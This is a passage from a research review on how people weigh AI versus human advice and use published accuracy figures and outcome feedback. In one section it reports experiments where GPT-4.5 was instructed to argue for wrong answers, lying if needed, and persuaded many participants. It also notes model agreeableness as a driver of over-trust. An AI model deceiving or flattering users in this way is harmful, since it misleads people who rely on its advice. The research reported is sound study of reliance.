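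Zehnle and colleagues also recorded how the AI's performance compared with the human's, though this information was unavailable for 275 of the 440 effects. Aversion was strongest when the AI was worse (−0.53) and weaker when the two were equal (−0.23). When the AI was better, the estimate was −0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. People do take relative performance into account, but on average they did not clearly prefer the AI even when it was better.

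Aversion has also shrunk over time. The average was between −0.33 and −0.47 in the periods before 2020 and −0.12 afterwards. The pooled studies end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who have used recent language models every day for years.

The pooled studies disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was more pronounced for robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots (−0.83), though from only 13 effects. Both found that AI fared worse when the same participants responded to both AI and humans than when each participant responded to only one. A page that shows AI and humans side by side may therefore make people more critical of the AI, although a fair comparison requires both.

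### People who judge advice and people who must act on it

People can rate advice highly and still not follow it. In *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, Jin, Yang and colleagues pooled studies of bystanders, who evaluated what an AI or a human had produced, and decision-makers, who chose whether to accept a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. In an example from the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans but were more likely to adopt the human ones.

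Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues also had to use the advice, and they favoured the algorithm. The stakes may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues found that the preference for human advice weakened when a decision had little personal relevance, and most people care less about a stranger's weight than about their own health.

Customers show a different pattern. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. Customers were somewhat sceptical of these agents but chose them and bought from them much as they did with human staff. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) found that customers responded less favourably to AI agents on average across 468 effect sizes.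 A shopper's purchase also depends on the product and the price, so it is weaker evidence of reliance on advice than a revised forecast.

### How rarely the pooled studies show errors

Few of the pooled experiments seem to have given participants anything like an accuracy record. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists more than 80 articles, and only five have titles that mention errors, accuracy or reliability. Most of the other titles concern topics such as job interviews, news articles, robots and medical care. Titles are only a rough guide to what participants were shown. One of the five is the study by Renier and colleagues, whose participants read about a single mistake in a story, while the title of Prahl and Van Swol's hospital experiment does not mention the bad advice its participants received.

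Neither Qin and colleagues nor Zehnle and colleagues list exposure to errors among the variables they analysed, so their averages can't show whether people who have seen an adviser's record respond differently from those who have seen only its label.

This also limits how well the two conditions that Qin and colleagues propose can reconcile the best-known papers, both in their pool. In the 2015 airline task, some people saw the model's errors and others did not, but all faced the same decision. A rating of the context is the same for both groups, so it cannot explain why one group chose the model less often. The errors may well have made the model seem less capable to the people who saw them. To test that, researchers would have to ask the participants themselves how capable they thought the model was, before and after they saw the record.

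## How people use a stated accuracy figure

If the university replaces its list of past forecasts with one sentence saying that the system was right for 90% of past applicants, the admissions officer sees how often the system errs but not the individual errors. Several research teams have given people a sentence like this and recorded how far they then followed the adviser. These experiments are the closest laboratory counterpart to a published summary record.

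Most of them use yes-or-no questions. On such questions, unless the officer has a clue to which answers are wrong, she should switch to the system's answer whenever they disagree if it is more accurate than she is, and never switch if it is less accurate. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The figure helps her mainly by showing whether the system is more accurate than she is.

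If she switches in only some disagreements, and can't tell the good switches from the bad ones, she gets only that share of the possible gain:

accuracy after advice = own accuracy + switching rate × (adviser's accuracy − own accuracy)

An officer who is right 60% of the time will be right 70% of the time if she switches to the answer of an 80%-accurate system in half of the cases where they disagree.

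### Speed dates and a model with a stated accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited 1,994 people online to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about one of the two people, including how attractive, sincere and funny that person had found the other. They guessed whether that person wanted a second date, saw a model's answer, and could then change their own.

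Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder of that figure with every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases. They chose 40 dates on which the four models gave identical answers, so everyone received the same advice, which was right 80% of the time.

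*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) gives approximate rates for this experiment. When participants saw no accuracy figure, their final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time, and they switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%, and these rounded rates imply that participants then switched in about 44% of disagreements.

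He and colleagues call this too little because 80% agreement falls short of 90% or 95% accuracy. But agreement should be judged against the participants' own accuracy, which makes the shortfall larger. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well as the model on the first 20 dates, and subgroup counts suggest that about three in five participants were right 60% of the time or less. Almost everyone who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate would therefore have done best to adopt its answer in every disagreement, unless they could tell when it was wrong.

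Not responding to the 70% figure was also a mistake by this standard. About nine in ten of the people who read it were themselves no more than 70% accurate, so most of them would have gained by switching every time. But about two in five of the people who read the 60% figure were more than 60% accurate, and they would have had good reason to keep their own answers if they had known this.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the stated figure improved accuracy. A participant who was right 60% of the time would have been right about 66% of the time after switching in 30% of disagreements, about 69% after switching in 44%, and 80% after always switching. Reading a high figure therefore improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points, out of a possible 14. These estimates assume that people switched at random, and anyone who could spot the model's mistakes would have done better.

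Yin and colleagues found that paying participants for correct answers did not significantly change how often they followed the model. Some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50, and others earned only the flat fee.

### Stated accuracy after people see results

After 20 dates, participants saw on a screen how many the model had got right and how many they had got right themselves, but not which answers were wrong. The model's score was always 80%. Participants then went through the other 20 dates.

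Knowing the model's score weakened the effect of the stated accuracy figure. In the first half, the figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. In the second half, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant.

Agreement with the model rose in all ten groups (five levels of stated accuracy, each with two levels of pay), even among people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and had just learned that it was right only 80% of the time. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people who watched a model's errors alongside their own became less willing to bet on it. The format may explain the difference, since the 2015 participants saw a series of misses and had to work out the comparison themselves, while Yin and colleagues' participants saw two totals. That would favour publishing a summary of a model's accuracy beside a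 human score. But the tasks and the measures of reliance also differed, and Yin and colleagues had no group that continued without feedback, so some of the rise could have come from people getting used to the model.

Most participants still followed the model too little. They now knew that it had been more accurate than they were, usually by a wide margin, yet no group's average switching rate is above about 60% in the paper's charts. At that rate, someone who was right 60% of the time alone would be right 72% of the time with the model's help, 8 percentage points below the model's accuracy.

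In a second experiment, with 757 new participants, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its score on the first 20 dates was either 55% or 100%. After a perfect score, people who had read 90% still followed the model more than people who had read 60%, but after a score of 55%, the two groups no longer differed significantly (p ≈ .5).

Whether they were right to respond this way depends on how well the score fits the stated figure. If the new dates resembled the ones behind the figure, the chances of such scores would be:

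| Stated accuracy | Score on 20 dates | Chance of a score that low or lower (11) or that high (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 11 right | 40% |
| 90% | 11 right | about 1 in 17,000 |
| 60% | 20 right | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 90% | 20 right | 12% |

A model that is 90% accurate would almost never get only 11 of 20 answers right, so someone who saw that score had good reason to decide that the stated figure did not apply to these dates and ignore it. The same reasoning applies to a model with a stated accuracy of 60% that gets all 20 right. People who had read the 60% figure should have switched every time after seeing that perfect score, but they still did not always do so. Participants therefore seem to have been more willing to discard a high stated figure after poor results than a low one after perfect results.

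Participants lost little accuracy by disregarding the 90% figure, because a model that is right 55% of the time is about as accurate as many of them were. They lost much more when they were reluctant to follow a model with a perfect score.

When the stated figure and the observed score differ only moderately, people should still rely mostly on the stated figure. Suppose a model was right in 450 of 500 test cases (90%) and then in 16 of 20 new ones (80%). The combined record is 466 out of 520, or 89.6%, so the new cases barely change the estimate. Participants in the first experiment faced roughly this situation, though they knew only that the original data set was "large". If the dates were comparable, they gave the 20 new cases too much weight relative to the stated figure. That probably harmed few of their decisions, because a model with 80% or 90% accuracy was better than almost all the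 participants.

### The effect of the score itself

The first two experiments could not show how much the observed accuracy mattered, because models with different scores gave advice on different dates. In a third experiment, with 1,042 participants, Yin and colleagues varied the model's score on the first 20 dates (55%, 80% or 100%) and then gave everyone the same advice on the next 20. The stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

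People followed the model more when its observed accuracy was higher, whichever stated figure they had read. The stated figure also mattered at every level of observed accuracy, including 55%. This seems to contradict the second experiment, but the stated figures were further apart this time (40 points instead of 30), which makes an effect easier to detect. Together, the two results suggest that a stated figure still has a small effect when observed accuracy is low.

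The model was right on 80% of the later dates, even for participants who had just seen it score 55%, so those who began relying on it less lost accuracy. An experimenter judging by outcomes would call this under-reliance, but the participants could not have known that the model was about to improve.

### Comparing the model with oneself

To find out why people changed their reliance after the feedback screen, Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons that participants might have made:

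- They might have compared the model's score with its stated accuracy. In that case, people who had read 90% or 95% should have relied on it less after seeing 80%. They relied on it more.
- They might have compared their own score with the stated accuracy. The test here is 176 people whose own score was above the 60% or 70% they had read but below the model's 80%. They should have relied on the model less, but their switching rates rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group.
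- They might have compared their own score with the model's. Only this explanation fits both results.

The last comparison is the right one. If people make it, a published record that includes human scores is enough, provided they also know their own score.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Nearly everyone in the first experiment scored below the model, so a general drift towards following the model would have produced much the same results. The rises in switching were also clearly significant only in the groups that read an accuracy figure of 60%, since only 30 of the 176 people had read a figure of 70%. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

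The second experiment is a better test, because the model sometimes scored only 55% and more people could beat it. The results mostly fit, except among participants who had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and learned that their own score was lower still. They should have relied on the model more, but their reliance did not change significantly. Perhaps the model's failure to reach its stated accuracy mattered more to them than its small advantage over them. Relying on it too little made little difference to accuracy for people who had scored just under 55%, but a substantial difference for anyone who had scored much lower.

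Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they can find out how well they predict. This would help the admissions officer only if she also learned the results. The 2015 airline task suggests that even this might not be enough.

### Three kinds of accuracy information at once

AI systems often attach a confidence score to each answer, the probability that the answer is right. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same speed-dating task to study how 1,224 people combined these scores with the system's stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and its accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%). The confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%.

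Participants also rated how likely each of the model's answers was to be right, which shows whether they believed the stated figure as well as whether they acted on it. Among people whose model would later score 55%, those who had read 90% rated its answers only 2.7 percentage points more likely to be right than those who had read 60%, before either group saw the score. These participants therefore failed to use the figure when they formed their beliefs about the model. The figure also had little effect on their decisions, with a switching rate only 5.5 points higher in the 90% group.

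This may be partly because every answer came with a confidence score. High confidence scores raised the same ratings by 7.2 points, perhaps because participants used the displayed score as a starting point for their own. But the scores had no reliable effect on how often people switched to the answer they were shown.

In the second half, every model gave the same answers and was right 80% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of information changed people's behaviour and beliefs, in standard deviations:

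| Information, higher level compared with lower | Rated chance that the answer is right | Switching to the model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | no detectable effect |
| Stated accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The observed score influenced switching about four times as much as the stated figure did. As in the earlier study, a higher stated figure made people switch more only if the observed score was high.

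Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too heavily on a score from only 20 dates. Their design can't really test this. In half of the combinations, the score contradicted the stated accuracy so sharply that a sensible person would have doubted the latter. (A 60% model would get 19 or more right in about one of every 1,900 sets of 20.) In the other half, the two roughly agreed, so it made little difference which one people used. A better test would pair a stated accuracy of 90% with a score of 75% or 80%, which a 90% model could easily produce by chance.

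Participants' own first answers were right 62.8% of the time in the second half, so they could have gained 17 points by always adopting the model's answer. If switching rates varied between people about as much as in the first half, the higher stated figure raised switching by about 6 points, and the higher observed score raised it by about 24. By the formula, the stated figure then added about 1 point to accuracy and the observed score about 4, both far less than the 17 points available. As in the earlier study, participants who had just seen the model score 55% had good reason not to follow it.

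### Explaining what 75% means

The response may be weak because people don't understand percentages well. In a test of this idea by He and colleagues, 281 people decided whether to approve loan applications. Participants studied twelve facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, made a decision, saw an AI system's answer and decided again. They earned £0.10 for each correct decision.

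One group saw only the system's answers. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read both this figure and an analogy comparing it to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the protection the AstraZeneca vaccine gave against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

| What participants saw | Participants | Correct final decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's answer | 87 | 54% |
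| The answer and the 75% figure | 92 | 55% |
| The answer, the figure and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

The figure had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy. The sample was large enough to rule out a big improvement, since the likely effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5. In the speed-dating results, a stated accuracy of 70% had not changed people's behaviour either.

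The system was right in 7 of the 10 cases. In a pilot study, 20 people who decided without its help were right 43% of the time, worse than guessing, because the researchers had deliberately included some difficult applications. Anyone who accepted every answer would have been right 70% of the time, 15 percentage points more than the people who saw the accuracy figure. Those people did worse because they rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. Across the three groups, however, about half of the mistakes came from rejecting correct answers and half from accepting wrong ones. Participants did not know how badly they would do alone, but rejecting the system's answers made sense only if they believed that they were more than 75% accurate or that they could tell when it was wrong.

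People who knew the subject of their analogy well reported understanding the system better and found the analogy more useful. Yet the group that saw analogies made significantly fewer correct decisions than the other two groups. How comfortable people were with numbers made no significant difference to their reliance on the system, which is further evidence against the idea that they couldn't understand the percentage. Of the 57 people who disliked the analogies, 14 said the figure was clear enough by itself.

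He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded participants that the system could be wrong. One participant wrote that the weather comparison helped them decide whether to take the advice "100% or not". A vivid reminder that a 75% accurate system is wrong one time in four can lead a person to rely on her own judgment, even if that is wrong more than half the time. However, the group did not follow the system significantly less often than the others, so the lower accuracy remains partly unexplained.

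In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies, each with four loan applications. They knew much less about French trains than about weather forecasts or the vaccine, but they relied on the system about equally with all three analogies. Because everyone saw analogies, the study could not retest whether analogies are harmful.

The explanation He and colleagues prefer is that participants overestimated their own skill. The pilot results make this plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy. A direct test would be to show one group the sentence "the system is right 75% of the time" and another group the same sentence followed by "people are right 43% of the time".

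### A low figure for a poor adviser

In all these studies, the model was usually at least as accurate as the people it advised, so the main danger was following it too little. By the same formula, following a less accurate adviser lowers a person's accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time and switches to a 40%-accurate adviser's answer in 30% of disagreements drops to 54%. If people switch about that often when they don't know an adviser's accuracy, a published figure could help by persuading them to stop.

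*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment on detecting lies. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth, with help from an AI adviser. Participants who did not know their adviser was poor did worse than they could have done alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was. A good adviser improved participants' judgments whether or not they knew how good it was.

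The stated accuracy figure helped people more with the bad adviser than with the good one. The speed-dating results are less encouraging, because people who read that the model was 60% accurate followed it about as often as people who saw no figure. But the model was no worse than most of those participants, so they had no strong reason to reject it. The lie-detection adviser was worse than its users, and telling them so corrected the error.

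A published accuracy figure may improve the admissions officer's decisions only slightly if her system is good. If the system is worse than she is, the figure could prevent real harm, but the supplier would have little commercial reason to publish it.

### The same figure for a person and an algorithm

A university could publish accuracy figures for its human assessors too. If an assessor and a system are equally accurate on the same kind of case, and their errors overlap equally with the officer's own, the officer should give them equal weight.

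Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested whether people use a stated accuracy figure. Participants imagined that they owned a house, studied photographs and the prices of comparable properties, and estimated the house's value. They then saw an estimate from either a website's algorithm or an experienced estate agent, and revised their own. Half of the conditions also gave the adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but imperfect.

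The researchers also varied the purpose of the estimate. Some participants were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a business loan application. The researchers expected the second group to examine the adviser more critically because they could expect somebody to check the value they reported.

Participants who were deciding whether to sell gave more weight to the advice when they were given its accuracy rate, whether it came from the agent or the algorithm. For participants who were reporting to a lender, the rate increased the weight they gave to the agent's advice much more than the weight they gave to the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that people under scrutiny notice the imperfection in the figure and hold it against an algorithm more than against a person.

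Another possible explanation is that participants already assumed the algorithm was highly accurate. They would then have learned little from a high but imperfect figure, while the same figure would have improved their opinion of the agent more. When participants saw no accuracy rate, they gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the sale, apparently because an algorithm seems objective. This explanation would also account for why the figure made the agent, but not the algorithm, seem more credible to people reporting a value.

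If people penalised the algorithm for being imperfect, they probably gave its advice too little weight. If the accuracy figure merely confirmed their expectations, their reliance may have been about right already. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a measure of how accurate people's own valuations were, as well as the weight they gave the advice. Still, if everyone knew the same accuracy rate, they should have ended up giving the agent and the algorithm similar weight, so comparing the final weights would be more informative than comparing how far the figure moved them.

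Two other studies suggest that people interpret identical evidence differently depending on the adviser. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite an experiment by Commerford and colleagues (2023) in which auditors who heard second-hand about specialists' errors discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a human specialist. The extra penalty for algorithms can therefore arise from a report of errors alone.

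People may also give an algorithm less credit than a human for the same record. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of past results, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. A weaker response is correct for the random device, because its past results don't help predict the next one. For the AI model, it is correct only if people were already more certain of its accuracy than of the human's, or had good reason to think its past results were less useful for predicting its next ones.

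## How people learn an adviser's accuracy from outcomes

Without a published accuracy figure, an admissions officer can still judge her system by how its forecasts turn out, but only if she learns the right answers, either after each case or after a batch. Researchers call this information outcome feedback. Some recent experiments have given people feedback after every case, and others have withheld it to test whether people can recognise a bad adviser on their own.

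### A language model that was always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four preregistered experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody moves a rock from a canoe into the water. The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a pilot got 47% right.

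Participants then discussed five of the questions in a text chat and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, lying if necessary. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the final question it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the researchers could see how the adviser's record affected participants' willingness to switch.

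The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% adopted the model's answer when the model had always been right, 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. The difference between 95% and 61% was clearly significant.

After seeing a model give four wrong answers out of four, 61% of people still followed its advice on the final question. That question was one of those on which the participant had been least confident. Average confidence was 21%, where 0% meant having no idea, and people who are nearly guessing often change their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of such a change as (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, which gives about 40% here. The share who followed the model was therefore about 21 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

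These switches did little harm because, on the final question, the model argued for the correct answer about half the time in every group. Accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. But participants did not know the model would be right that often, and four errors in a row gave them good reason to expect a fifth. On a two-choice question, that meant keeping their own answer.

A participant who started with high expectations could defend switching to the model's answer. Suppose her experience of chatbots amounted to seeing 9 right answers out of 10. After four errors, her estimate would be 9 out of 14, or 64%, still better than guessing. But a 90%-accurate adviser would get four independent questions wrong only once in 10,000 times, so she should have suspected that this one was unlike the chatbots she knew. Participants did notice a problem, rating the model that was always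 wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them followed it anyway.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The model's record had no detectable effect on the share who adopted its answer on the final question, which was 90% if the model had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

### Losing a confident right answer

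Experiment 3 made persuasion harder. The final question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also assigned some to a conversation and others to a one-line hint that stated the model's answer without reasons. The table shows how many people switched from their right answer to the model's wrong one. By chance, fewer than 3% would be expected to do so.

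| What participants received | Model right on all four earlier questions | Model wrong on all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48% of people who talked to a consistently wrong model were persuaded to abandon an answer they had been nearly certain of, compared with 38% for the better model. The difference was not significant, so there is no evidence that people preferred the worse model, only that they couldn't tell it from the better one. With feedback, the share misled by the consistently wrong model fell to 21%.

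Feedback also made people easier to mislead when the model had a good record. The 67% who followed the model's wrong answer on the final question had good reason to, because the model had been right all four times before, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Confidence was a poor guide to these questions generally, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. A count of accepted wrong answers would still treat the 67% as the worst over-reliance in the table.

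Outside the laboratory, an adviser with a good record will usually be right again. If it is right in 90% of its disagreements with a user, she will be right in about 40% of them if she follows it in 38%, and in about 64% if she follows it in 67%.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and then falls rather than grows. Their other experiments mostly fit that description, but this one suggests trust can also grow. The 29-point gap between 67% and 38% is about three standard errors, so confirmation of a good record probably raised reliance. Some of the rise may have come from what participants learned about themselves.

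### Human advisers with the same record

In Experiment 4, US adults discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including cases where they and the adviser had agreed from the start. When a person and their adviser disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had any record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

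A good record also increased adoption of the model's answers more than adoption of human advisers' answers. On the final question, 90% of people adopted the model's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, compared with 55% if it had been right on two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which do not differ significantly.

Unlike Logg and colleagues, who gave identical advice two labels, Jones and colleagues called both advisers "an advisor", and the advisers' arguments differed. Almost everyone who talked to the model recognised it as AI, but people who talked to a human were about evenly split on whether it was AI, and their guess made no significant difference to whether they were persuaded. The human advisers were ordinary participants, who had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the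 model's. When they defended a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model.

Weak arguments could also explain why a good record helped the human advisers so little, since someone who defends a right answer with an invented fact may seem to have been lucky. Herold and colleagues showed people only sequences of results and found the opposite pattern, with a higher success rate raising expectations most for the human forecaster. A published record also gives results without arguments, so their experiment may be the better guide to how people would read one.

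### Why these participants relied too much

Participants in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion relied too little on an algorithm they had seen err. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of adviser. The 2015 model was better than the human forecasters, so the main mistake people could make was to reject it. People could hardly rely too little on a model that was always wrong. The 2015 participants who saw the model's errors also saw the right answers. When Jones and colleagues showed their participants the right answers, those participants also followed a bad adviser less.

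Reliance on the language model was still high, and researchers have tested only one of the likely reasons, conversation, by random assignment. In Experiment 3, conversation made the model more persuasive overall, with 42% of people following it after a conversation and 17% after a bare hint. The 2015 forecasts were bare numbers and lacked this advantage. But the effect of the model's record on how many people followed it did not differ significantly between hints and conversations, so there is no clear evidence that conversation makes people more forgiving of errors.

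In all four experiments, people were easier to persuade when they had been less sure of their own answers. The model also succeeded 84% of the time on the low-confidence final questions of the first two experiments, compared with 42% in the conversations of Experiment 3. This evidence is correlational because the experiments didn't randomly assign confidence levels. Other differences could contribute, such as the model arguing only for wrong answers in Experiment 3.

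No experiment has tested whether the lack of a competing human forecast matters. Most of the 2015 participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, while these participants could accept one answer and reject the next. Experiment 4 included human advisers, but each participant had only one adviser, so none had to choose between a person and the model.

Changed expectations of AI are a plausible explanation, but equally untested. People followed the model readily in their first conversation, and Zehnle and colleagues found that average aversion to AI had shrunk since 2020. Researchers would have to repeat the 2015 experiments with the same forecasts and payments to separate the effect of changes in people from that of a different task. The payments also differed, since Jones and colleagues did not reward correct answers.

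### Learning at half speed

If people learn slowly from outcomes, they will rely too much on bad advisers and too little on good ones. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) directly measured how quickly people learn. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order, with ten trials each. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures.

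On each of the 7,200 trials, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. Before each task, they had said how much one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate, and the researchers used those replies to calculate how fast each person should learn.

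Suppose a participant estimates that an adviser is right 70% of the time, and says she would raise her estimate to 73% after one right answer or lower it to 63% after one wrong answer. She would make these changes if her starting estimate rested on nine earlier cases. If she counts each new outcome as one more case, as Bayes' rule for revising probabilities requires, her estimate should fall to about 49% after ten trials with three right answers.

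People changed their estimates in the right direction, but at roughly half the Bayesian rate. After seeing the assistant fail seven times out of ten, this participant would still give it about a 60% chance of being right. If it had been right nine times out of ten, her estimate would be about 75%, instead of the 81% that Bayes' rule gives. Participants decided whether to use the assistant based mainly on these estimates, so slow learning would also make their reliance on it slow to change.

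One weakness of the benchmark is that it assumes people truthfully reported how much one outcome would change their minds. If they exaggerated, their actual learning was slow only compared with an exaggerated prediction. Still, the result agrees with the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, where people lowered their bids by much less than the tool's additional errors seemed to justify.

Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict, because a person who knows little about a system may reasonably take good performance on one task as a sign of good performance on another. In this experiment that expectation was wrong, and a user who had just seen the assistant do well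 with pictures would have started the grammar task too optimistic.

### Advice that gets worse

An adviser's accuracy can also change while people are using its advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, by Peters and Scharlau (2025), 131 people judged images alone, then judged the same kind of images in a later session with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two categories, and others decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for 72 trials, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the last 72. The published procedure mentions feedback only for practice with the shapes, so participants apparently had to spot the bad advice for themselves.

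They managed this fairly well. Participants' final answers matched 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the incorrect advice. Peters and Scharlau report performance as d′, a measure of how well people tell two categories apart. If participants did not favour either category, their scores correspond roughly to these accuracies:

| Stage | Accuracy of the advice | Participants' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
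| Earlier session, alone | no advice | 68% |
| Good advice | 90% | 84% |
| Declining advice | 60% on average | 75% |
| Good advice again | 90% | 84% |

During the decline, participants did better than the advice and better than they had done alone, although practice may account for some of the improvement. When the advice was good, they would have done better by always accepting it. Participants in this study resisted wrong advice more successfully than many of the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, perhaps because they could check each answer against the image in front of them and the adviser did not argue with them.

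Participants also rated their trust after every two blocks of 24 trials and at the end. According to the paper's results, trust fell and distrust rose by the end of the decline, and neither recovered when the advice improved. The paper's abstract says the reverse, and the signs of the published regression estimates seem to fit the abstract. But Paderborn University's *AI study shows* quotes Peters as saying that trust fell, and Peters (2025) repeats this in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*. The performance figures are firmer evidence than the ratings, and they show that people benefited from the advice as much after the decline as before it.

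Trust did not change noticeably when accuracy first fell to 75%. At that point participants had seen one block at the lower rate, with about 6 errors instead of the usual 2 or 3. Such a small difference is easy to miss, and it gave them little reason to change their minds. A publisher who checks thousands of cases could detect the same fall much sooner than any one user.

A general warning did not seem to help people find the AI's mistakes. Peters and Scharlau told about half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group.

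### Judging an adviser by agreement

People who never learn the right answer can still see how often an adviser agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, studied this way of judging a model. How well it works depends on the user's own accuracy. If her errors and the adviser's are independent, the share of two-choice questions on which they agree is

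agreement = (her accuracy × adviser's accuracy) + (her error rate × adviser's error rate)

The people who most need advice learn the least about an adviser's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. A user who is right 90% of the time would agree with a 90%-accurate adviser on 82% of questions and with a coin-tossing one on 50%, so she could soon tell them apart. A user who is right 55% of the time would agree with them on 54% and 50% of questions respectively, and would need more than a thousand cases to notice the difference reliably.

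Agreement is also misleading when the adviser and the user make the same mistakes, because each shared error looks like confirmation. An adviser that repeats the user's opinion would always agree with her, even when she was wrong. Jones and colleagues mention agreeableness among the features of language models that could lead people to trust them too much.

In their own experiments, agreement gave participants no information about the model's accuracy, because the model agreed with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions however accurate it was. This made the test clean but removed a clue that people often have. Earlier experiments with human advisers, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), found that people could sometimes recognise better advice without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants estimated the dates of historical events,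 where an adviser who is centuries out is easy to spot.

People can recognise an adviser's bad answer without becoming wary of the adviser. In Experiment 2, when the model disagreed with people on the early questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong, so they evidently could reject some of the false answers. Yet on the final question they followed both models equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

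### What a record could supply when users never learn the answer

A published record could give users the results of checks they cannot make themselves. The benefit could be large if an adviser is poor. In the Experiment 3 conversations, feedback more than halved the share of people misled by a consistently wrong model. A record showing the same four errors would contain much of the same information, but people may respond to it less, and none of these experiments tested one. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a stated accuracy figure affected people's decisions about a quarter as much as a score they had observed.

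The university could make its record more like feedback by having people make their own predictions first, as Yin and colleagues suggest. The officer would predict the results of a set of past students, then see the actual results along with her total score and the system's.

Both the university and the officer have to wait for the students' marks. Some questions that people ask language models, such as whether to end a friendship, may never have an agreed right answer to publish. A model's accuracy record can only cover questions that have one, so the user has to decide whether skill at those questions indicates how well the model will answer hers.

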